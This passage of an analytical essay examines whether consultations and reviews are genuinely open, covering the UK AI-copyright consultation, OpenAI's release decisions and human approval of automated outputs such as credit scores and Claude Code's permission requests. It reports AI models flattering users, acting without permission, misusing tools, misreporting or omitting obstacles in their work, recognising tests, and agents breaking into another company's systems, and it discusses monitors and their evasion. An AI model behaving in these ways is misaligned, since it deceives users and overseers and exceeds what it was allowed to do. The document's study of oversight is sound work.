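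The templates may also explain why the government's framing had so little visible effect. Creators had organizations that could read the proposal and respond in their own terms. Haringey's claimants mostly had only the council's booklet, and hardly any of them mentioned the options it left out. But the creators also saw all the main options, so the comparison can't show how much the organizations contributed.

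### The criteria applied

The requirement that the proposal was still at a formative stage is the hardest to assess. A stated preference is compatible with it. So is the phrase "our plan", because the full sentence refers to a plan for delivering a copyright framework and doesn't name option 3. The order of the questions suggests a leaning, but it is weak evidence of a closed mind. Based on the December 2024 documents alone, a court would probably find predisposition.

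The UK government explained the alternatives much better than Haringey did, but people still had trouble judging its preferred option, option 3, because nobody knew what effect it would have. The government later acknowledged that this depends on how many copyright owners opt out. The proposal could therefore have ended up close to either of two other options. If opting out were easy, most valuable works might leave the scheme, and developers would need licences much as they do now. If it were difficult, option 3 would work almost like option 2.

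The main list also omitted a compulsory licence, which would let developers use any work they had lawful access to but require them to pay for it. India proposed such a scheme in December 2025. Under the rule in Haringey's case, this omission would matter only if compulsory licensing had been a realistic alternative a year earlier, and the UK government still considers it untested.

People had ten weeks to reply, including Christmas. Haringey gave its residents nearly twelve weeks on a less technical subject. But 11,520 replies arrived, so time was probably not a serious obstacle for organized groups, though a freelance illustrator without a template might have found it harder to reply.

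The criteria require the government to take the replies into account, but not to adopt the most popular option, because a consultation isn't a vote. The government says that officials read each reply individually, and it published detailed summaries of the arguments, including those of the few who supported option 3. It did not adopt the option that 81% wanted. One reason it gave was a risk that exists however many people support that option. If models trained abroad had to comply with British copyright law, some developers might withdraw them from the UK, which would hurt the businesses that use them.

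The consultation would probably pass all four tests. The government also never introduced option 3, so there was no final decision that opponents could ask a court to quash.

### Why the preference changed

Parliament had required the UK government to report on its progress. In December 2025 the government published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a short statement of the work done so far. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament the same day that the policy had to support both AI and the creative industries (UK Parliament, *Statement on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

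In the report of 18 March 2026, the government announced that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It promised not to reform copyright until it was confident that the changes would meet its objectives. In the meantime, it proposed to gather more evidence, watch the court cases abroad and work with industry on transparency, but not to intervene in the licensing market.

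The government's decision to give up a declared preference after a consultation is evidence that it had an open mind when it consulted. That evidence is weaker if something else would have forced the change anyway, and several things might have.

Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* (2025) reports that the creative industries ran a sustained campaign, led by many of their best-known figures, and that the opposition spread to Parliament. The House of Lords tried to add copyright provisions to a bill on data, and the bill went back and forth between the two houses. Under the compromise described in Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, the government had to publish an economic assessment and a report. It could still pursue option 3, but ministers would have to defend their position in public.

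After a consultation in 2021, the previous government decided to introduce a broad copyright exception with no opt-out, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). It abandoned the plan after what Reed Smith's *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright* calls "intense lobbying" by the creative industries. Two governments in a row have therefore retreated on this issue under pressure from the same opponents.

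The reversal is weaker evidence that ministers had open minds if pressure would have forced closed-minded ministers to reverse too. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an observer thinks ministers were equally likely to have had open or closed minds, and that open-minded ministers would have had an 80% chance of dropping option 3. If closed-minded ministers would have had only a 10% chance of dropping it, the reversal should make the observer 89% sure that the ministers' minds were open (0.8 ÷ 0.9). If pressure would have raised that 10% chance to 60%, the observer should be only 57% sure (0.8 ÷ 1.4).

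Some of the government's reasons are hard to attribute to the creators' campaign. Several AI developers also opposed option 3, because they expected so many owners to opt out that the exception would be nearly useless. The government repeated this argument and treated the problem as serious. It also admitted that it had "limited and uncertain evidence" about how copyright affects AI in the UK. If it learned of these problems from the replies, the consultation worked as it should.

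But much of that uncertainty must have existed in December 2024, when the government was confident enough to name a preferred option. Thin evidence is also a convenient explanation if ministers don't want to say that a campaign made them retreat. The warning in *Bovis* applies here too, since an official report can support a decision without giving the true reasons for it. The advice ministers received in 2025, with its dates, would be better evidence than the report, because it might show whether ministers gave up on option 3 after officials had analysed the arguments or while the bill was in trouble.

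It may not matter much legally whether arguments or protests persuaded ministers, because protests are responses too, and a government that yields to them has not predetermined the result. It matters more for legitimacy. If ministers were mainly counting letters, people with a good argument and no campaign have less reason to accept the outcome. Those people could include the 3% and freelance artists whom the big organizations don't represent.

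The reversal also doesn't show whether the government has changed its mind, because a government that still wanted an exception might also postpone reform to collect evidence while it waited for the opposition to tire. The next consultation would be easier to trust if the government asked people which option they preferred before asking whether they agreed with its preferred option, and if it tested each option against the creators' objectives as well as the developers'. It should also count template replies separately, so that readers can tell how many people wrote their own.

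## Release decisions at AI developers

The UK government could give up its preferred option because it hadn't yet changed the law. An AI developer has less room to change its mind if its safety results arrive after it has told customers when to expect a model. Three decisions at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, show how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether the developer could still have decided against release when the results came in.

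### A launch party before the tests

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI promised at the time not to release a model that scored above "Medium" risk until safeguards had brought its score back down to Medium.

In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet it. According to the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

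The party is weak evidence that the result was fixed in advance, since employees expected the model to pass and a company can cancel a party. The single week of testing matters more, because a short test is less likely to find a problem. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one model in ten has a serious flaw, and that a month of testing would reveal it 90% of the time but a week only 50% of the time. A model that passes a month of tests then has about a 1% chance of being flawed (0.01 ÷ 0.91), compared with about 5% for one that passes a week of tests (0.05 ÷ 0.95). Someone who hears only that the model passed can't tell which figure applies.

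OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", although the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said that it had run extensive internal and external tests and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the team that ran the tests told the Post anonymously that a week was enough to complete them, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and not the best way to run them.

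The same person gave OpenAI's best defence. He said that in April he had agreed a "fallback plan" with the company's leaders, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the tests found anything alarming.

If this account is right, the testers could still have stopped the new version but probably not the launch. That is a reasonable arrangement, because they had already checked the fallback model, and having it made the new version much easier to refuse. But it would have helped only if the alarming result had appeared in time and somebody had recognized it. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which receives a scorecard of the risks and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse the results.

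Two people who left that year described a wider problem. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of very advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, said he had noticed a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February, so he was presumably describing earlier products.

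### When the numbers looked good

A company can be free to refuse and still be misled by its own evidence. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company describes what it knew before the launch:

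- Its automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
- A small number of users had tried the update, and they seemed to like it.
- Some of the experts who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI considered withholding the update because the experts were uneasy about it. The company launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

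The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI then tried the update on other users and measured its success partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please people was likely to score well. The evidence could therefore favour a launch without anyone selecting it in bad faith, as the prosecutor did.

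OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It tested for deception and hallucination, in which a model states false things as fact, but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch. The process therefore resembled the two-box form, because the people deciding could see evidence of bad behaviour but had no agreed rule that a bad score would stop a launch.

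By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the metrics look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

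OpenAI could withdraw the model quickly because it ran on the company's own computers. A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone may have copied them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this point that July when the company postponed an open-weight model indefinitely for more safety tests, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). A company that plans to publish weights therefore has to be able to call off the release beforehand.

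### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns*, 2026).

OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission, used external tools when that was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Journal's report did not identify the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor':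 OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

GPT-6.1 Astra was also less "lazy" than earlier models, an improvement customers would have noticed. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. In 2025, good results with users had outweighed the experts' doubts about GPT-4o. This time OpenAI did not let a gain in persistence outweigh the deception, as it had promised after the sycophancy episode.

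Jain explained the decision in public, but the coverage doesn't name the person or committee that made it or estimate its cost. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, only about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1's planned release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile postponed its stock market listing until the following year and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but doesn't connect either to the cancelled model.

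The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI can refuse an update late in the process, but weaker evidence that it could refuse a flagship model. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September, so the company was giving up only an improvement. The timing also made refusal easier. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, that summer, and politicians were paying attention, so launching a more deceptive model that October could have harmed OpenAI more than shelving it.

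The release of GPT-6.2 Astra makes the cancellation harder to interpret. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults OpenAI had cited for holding back GPT-6.1.

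OpenAI may have had a good reason for treating the two models differently. The fault could be much milder in GPT-6.2, and failing to mention an obstacle may be less serious than falsely claiming to have done something. But OpenAI could also have relaxed its standard after a costly delay. An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests, and the pass mark that applied to each, to tell these explanations apart.

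GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, so thezvi argues that similar scores for the two models may conceal a decline.

### Fixing a rule and fixing a result

To run a fair test, a developer has to set a rule beforehand for which decision will follow from each possible result. If the rule leads to release for every result that could realistically occur, the developer has fixed the decision in advance. This may have been true of the committee described at the start of this subject, whose company had already taken orders for the 14th.

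The wording of a commitment doesn't always reveal which kind it is:

| Commitment | What the developer has fixed | Could a bad test result stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| "We will launch on the 14th." | The result | No |
| "We won't launch if the model deceives users in more than 1% of tests." | A rule | Yes |
| "We won't launch if the model deceives users in every test." | A rule in form, the result in practice | Almost never |
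| "We will launch once the model is safe enough." | An expected result, with the rule still to be settled | Only if "safe enough" has a definite meaning |

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 was closest to the last row. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company also said it would eventually release the model. OpenAI kept many of the affected tasks on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. It restarted a large training run on 28 August and released the model six days later.

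A developer can say that a model will come out eventually and still have an open mind, just as a minister can after stating a preference. OpenAI paused work to its own detriment, which suggests that the new requirements were real. But the episode took less than four weeks, and outsiders can't tell whether the model was ready because the safeguards met a standard set on 7 August or because OpenAI decided that what it had by September was good enough.

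A rule fixed in advance helps by keeping out the sales team's last-minute pleas, but it can also exclude a good objection that nobody foresaw. In April 2025, a rule based only on OpenAI's existing tests would have approved the sycophantic update. Developers can avoid this by listing results that are enough to stop a launch, while leaving reviewers free to refuse for other reasons.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

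Crossing a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't stop a release, although the thresholds sound like rules of this kind. According to Fortune (2026), a "High" rating is supposed to trigger tighter security, safeguards against misuse, protection against the model misbehaving when OpenAI uses it heavily for internal research, and help for other cybersecurity teams. The next level in cybersecurity is "Critical". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level and released it with stronger protections.

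This may be consistent with the 2024 promise, which applied to the risk that remained *after* safeguards. Still, the decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough. The threshold only determines when that has to be assessed, and OpenAI makes the assessment itself.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the company follows its rules either. In July 2026, some experts told Fortune they doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented the protections against misbehaving models that a High rating requires. Fortune had reported a similar complaint in February. This matters beyond the companies because new laws increasingly build companies' safety frameworks into their reporting requirements. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore examined what twelve companies' frameworks commit them to, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as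 aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also links safeguards to what a model can do. It contained a stronger rule, a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, until Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

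The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may simply overtake it. Others would then release the same dangerous capabilities, and the careful company would have less influence over how people use them. Withdrawing a promise the company no longer expects to keep also has some merit. The judge's threat to acquit unless the evidence was perfect, for example, gained her nothing if the prosecutor expected her to give in.

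The publication Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses", and the new condition supports that description. The old pledge required a pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, but now the requirement also depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, which has nothing to do with how dangerous its model is. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so if every developer adopted this condition, none would have to pause, however alarming its test results were.

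OpenAI's decision in August to pause some of its work is a partial counterexample to the claim that a company can't stop alone. OpenAI announced the pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. But OpenAI restarted its large training run before the end of the month, with only some smaller runs still on hold, so the episode doesn't show what a developer would do if making a model safe took a year.

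### The case for having a schedule

Developers can reasonably argue that testing needs a schedule as much as marketing does, so a launch date doesn't prove that they have already made up their minds. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's team began dry runs a few weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Without a date, the evaluators wouldn't have known when to be available, and the testers might have had even less time with the finished model. Launch dates can also change. OpenAI called off planned releases of its open-weight model in 2025 and of GPT-6.1 Astra.

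This shows that a schedule needn't decide the matter, but it can still push the decision in one direction. Suppose that releasing a flawed model would cost a company *H* and that refusing to launch would cost it *C*. If the company considers only its own money, it should launch whenever the chance of a flaw, *p*, is low enough that

*p* < *C* ÷ *H*

Suppose that launching with a flaw would cause $1 billion in harm (*H*), and that refusing to launch would cost $10 million before anyone outside the company has heard about the launch. The company should then refuse if it thinks the chance of a flaw is above 1%. If an announcement, advance orders and a booked venue raise the cost of refusing to $100 million, it should refuse only above 10%. The same test results could therefore stop a launch in March, before the announcement, but not in May, after it, even though nobody has forbidden a refusal.

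A developer can keep its schedule and lower *C*. It can give customers a range of dates, or announce nothing until the review is over. It can also prepare a fallback, as OpenAI did in 2024, so that it still has something to launch if the new model is refused. The reviewers have to be happy to see the fallback released, or they will face the same pressure to approve it.

### Records that would settle the matter

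According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These arrangements create several opportunities to stop a release, but outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone could in practice have used them in a particular case, because companies keep most of the evidence private.

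The most useful record would be the criteria for refusing a release, dated to show that the company wrote them before it saw the results. In the case of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, if OpenAI had a written limit for inaccurate reporting in September, anyone with access to the scores could check whether it applied the same limit in November. The company would have to explain any later change to the limit, but a change wouldn't prove bad faith, since the first version might have been a mistake.

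Test results should also be dated. On the day OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute published a study in which GPT-6 Astra launched simulated cyberattacks on its own initiative much more often than two earlier models, according to AFP. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra more than three weeks earlier, on 3 September. If it knew the results before the release, it must have decided that its safeguards were adequate. If it learned them afterwards, it could reject the release only by withdrawing a model that people were already using.

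Minutes of the meeting would show who made the decision, what options they had and whether anyone disagreed. They should also record what the company planned to do if the reviewers refused. In 2024 the public learned of the fallback plan only because someone described it to a newspaper. Minutes written for publication may be as staged as President Johnson's debate in July 1965, so messages sent before the meeting would be a useful check. A request to the sales team for a new launch date, sent while the tests were still running, would be better evidence that the decision was open than a page of searching questions in the minutes.

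Outsiders can understand past refusals more easily than any other evidence, but they also need to know how many decisions the company made. If an open review would stop one launch in ten, it would still approve 20 in a row about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so a long run of approvals is a reason for suspicion but not proof that the reviewers are powerless. One famous refusal proves only that the company could refuse that model, and it may have chosen to refuse an update it could easily do without.

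Decisions not to release a model may also leave the least public record. OpenAI publishes reports on its safety tests when it launches a major model, so a model that never launches doesn't prompt one. The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules covers models it has released, but it covers models in internal use only in some cases. A short public report on each shelved model, giving the test it failed and the score it needed to pass, would let readers compare it with the next model the company approves.

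## People who approve what an AI system has already settled

People usually meet to decide whether to release an AI system, and newspapers sometimes report the decision. Once the system is in use, people make many smaller oversight decisions, such as whether to accept a score, a recommendation or a command, and hardly anyone records them. These people have the power to refuse and, unlike the people whose AI adviser had a hidden goal, they usually have nobody trying to steer them. They can still end up approving whatever the system produces.

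### A credit score that counted as the decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving a negative report about her from SCHUFA, a private company that rates creditworthiness. SCHUFA's score estimates how likely somebody is to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved.

OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase some that she thought were wrong. The company told her her score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

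That last point mattered because of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA could argue that it had only prepared a decision that somebody else made.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned in three steps:

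1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to cover calculating a probability about somebody.
2. SCHUFA calculated the probability automatically.
3. The score affected people significantly, because the German court had found that banks refused almost every consumer whose score was too low.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in the law. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the bank alone had counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information, and the bank generally couldn't have given it because it didn't know how the score worked.

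Such scoring is now forbidden unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. Whether a score counts as a decision or only as advice could therefore vary from bank to bank.

### The advisers who could overrule the algorithm

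Later cases strengthened the right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court considered the case of a customer whom a mobile phone operator had turned away because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the customer must get enough information to understand and challenge the decision. The Wiesbaden court that had referred OQ's case then rejected the regulator's view that SCHUFA had already told her enough, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

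Regulators have also acted where no human was involved. In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870, whose automated score had led an energy supplier to automatically reject a customer (noyb's *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870*). In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers who had low ratings or whom it suspected of fraud. Uber has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

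Article 22 is harder to apply when a person really does have a role between the system's output and the final decision. Austria's public employment service developed an algorithm that sorted job seekers into groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work. People in the low group could still get most kinds of support, but not expensive specialized training. An adviser interviewed each job seeker and could change the person's group.

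In *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, noted that nobody disputed the right of advisers at the Public Employment Service (AMS) to make the final decision. It still overturned an earlier ruling in the service's favour and sent the case back, so the advisers' formal power to decide was not enough to resolve the case. In September 2025 the lower court approved the service's algorithm again, because advisers kept full authority and could override it using other information (Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025)).

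PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the safeguards that persuaded the court. The service trained advisers to look for things the algorithm missed, such as debts, housing problems and motivation. Advisers could ask for an explanation of a classification, and the algorithm couldn't overwrite their corrections. Each office monitored the corrections so it could step in if an adviser accepted everything.

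The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations anyway. The Austrian court saw no sign that advisers did this, given their instructions and the monitoring. I find this less convincing than the European court's reasoning about SCHUFA, which relied on what banks did with low scores. The Austrian court seems to have relied mostly on what the service had told its advisers to do. Data on how often advisers changed a classification, and whether those changes were right, would have been better evidence.

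### How people stop refusing

A person who follows a computer's advice isn't necessarily being lazy. Suppose that a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, and a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the system is right about 83% of the time:

0.95 × 0.2 ÷ (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.83

A reviewer who knows these figures, but can't tell which cases are the exceptions, should nearly always defer to the system. Her approval then adds nothing, however conscientious she is. She will approve about 50 errors in 1,000 cases.

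She could do better if something warned her when the system was likely to be wrong. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that most AI systems lack such warnings. A radiologist who sees that a patient failed to hold their breath during an MRI scan knows that the image will be inaccurate. An AI system can give a wrong answer with high confidence and no visible sign of error. Its users have to rely on general claims about its accuracy, and some trust it too much while others trust it too little.

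Refusing may also become harder with time, because overseers who rely on AI can keep the authority to disagree while gradually losing the knowledge they need to use it. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which financial professionals reported that, as they relied more on AI, they lost knowledge of their customers' data and of how to work without the software. Doctors who had relied on such systems were less confident in their own diagnoses.

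Time limits can have the same effect much faster. A claims handler who has to process 200 payments in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the handler can check at most 42 and must approve the other 158 unread or miss the target. A manager who sets that target has decided that most of the program's recommendations will go through, probably without thinking of it as a decision about oversight.

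The screen usually shows one recommendation, so the handler asks whether anything is wrong with it, which is easier than asking what the claimant should get. The recommendation may also depend on choices the handler never sees. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) gives the example of translating a person's need into a predicted cost. The handler can reject the number but can't easily recover what the translation left out. Austria's algorithm recorded education on a scale with only three levels, so advisers had to ask about everything else.

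Disagreeing with the system tends to take more effort than agreeing, and it exposes the reviewer to more blame. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while overriding it may require a written reason or a supervisor's permission. A reviewer who follows a bad recommendation can also blame the system, which isn't possible after overriding a good one. The employer can make the effort more equal by requiring a short reason for approvals too, at least in a random sample of cases.

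### Approving an AI agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is an AI agent, meaning it carries out tasks itself instead of only giving advice. By default, it originally asked permission before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic writes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

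Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic report that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for a whole task. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission requests.

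To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. They recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. The researchers also gave the same commands to auto mode, a program that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user.

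The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

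These results come from a company with an interest in showing that its product is safe, and the testers, who were not protecting their own files, may have been less careful than people working on code they care about. The 89% is also hard to interpret without knowing the share of *harmless* commands that auto mode blocks, because a program that blocked everything would catch 100%. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions contain at least one block, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

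Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Auto mode would also look better if the safety systems flagged more of its harmless sessions.

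In response, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August, though users who had chosen another default could keep it. In auto mode, a program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions for high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

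I think the change is reasonable for routine commands, given how little the requests were achieving. Users can focus on plans, which they do sometimes reject, and on rules about what the agent must never do. But Anthropic now supplies both the agent and its reviewer, so users depend on the company for a judgement they used to make themselves, at least formally. Outside tests therefore matter more. Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial examples designed to get past it. The program missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

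### What an approval rate can show

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are approving requests without reading them. They might refuse very little because nearly all the requests are fine. Suppose that two reviewers each receive 10,000 requests, of which 200 are bad, and each refuses 300. One reads carefully and the other refuses at random:

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
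| All requests approved | 97% | 97% |
| Good requests approved | 98.9% (9,690 of 9,800) | 97% (9,506 of 9,800) |
| Bad requests approved | 5% (10 of 200) | 97% (194 of 200) |

Both reviewers have the same overall approval rate, but the careful one stops 190 bad requests and the random one stops six. The important measure is the gap between the approval rates for good and bad requests, which is about 94 percentage points for the careful reviewer and zero for the random one.

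The overall rate is more informative if we know roughly how many requests are bad. If a share *b* of requests are bad, somebody who refuses a share *r* of all requests can catch at most *r* ÷ *b* of the bad ones. If 10% of Claude's requests were bad, users who refused 3% would miss at least 70% of the bad ones. If only 1% were bad, the same users could catch every one.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86.4% of requests that were definitely bad. If they approved ordinary requests at the same 97% rate as real users, the gap between the two rates would be only about 11 points, much closer to the random reviewer's gap than to the careful reviewer's.

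The same problem affects the finding about German banks. A bank that studied each application independently might also refuse nearly everyone with a low score, because the score was usually right. To tell whether the score influenced the bank or the bank reached the same conclusion independently, a court would need to know what the bank did when the score was wrong.

### When reviewers know something the system doesn't

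There is at least one good example of people catching a system's errors in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline using a computed risk score. A technical fault sometimes made the displayed score wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

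The call workers probably did better than the coding testers because they had other information about the family. A tester had little information beyond the text of the command, which auto mode could also read. The Austrian advisers, like the call workers, have other information, because they interview each job seeker. This gives some support to the court's decision, although the advisers may not use what they learn to go against the computer's advice.

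An organization can also help reviewers think independently by asking for their opinion before it shows them the system's answer. This takes longer, but it creates a record of disagreements, including those where the reviewer later deferred to the system. The organization could then check whether the reviewer or the system was right.

### Article 14 and the human signature

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, the company that provides the system has to design it so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate:

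- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

These duties can apply even if a person formally makes the final decision, such as whom to hire. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* says they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include many in recruitment and performance evaluation. It also warns that a nominal review is unlikely to satisfy the GDPR, which already applies.

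Article 14 requires that overseers be *able* to do these things, but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. Anthropic's testers could easily have refused the dangerous command. Claude Code is not what the Act's drafters had in mind as a high-risk system, but the experiment shows that people who are able to refuse a command may still approve it.

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then legitimize a flawed algorithm, because the promise of a human check makes officials and the public more willing to accept it. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the person who approved the decision. Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to provide evidence that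 the proposed oversight works.

Researchers who design oversight accept much of this. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They want organizations to assign the job to particular people, train them, and give them enough time and authority. They also treat correcting individual outputs, monitoring the system's performance over time and enforcing legal duties as separate tasks that may need different people.

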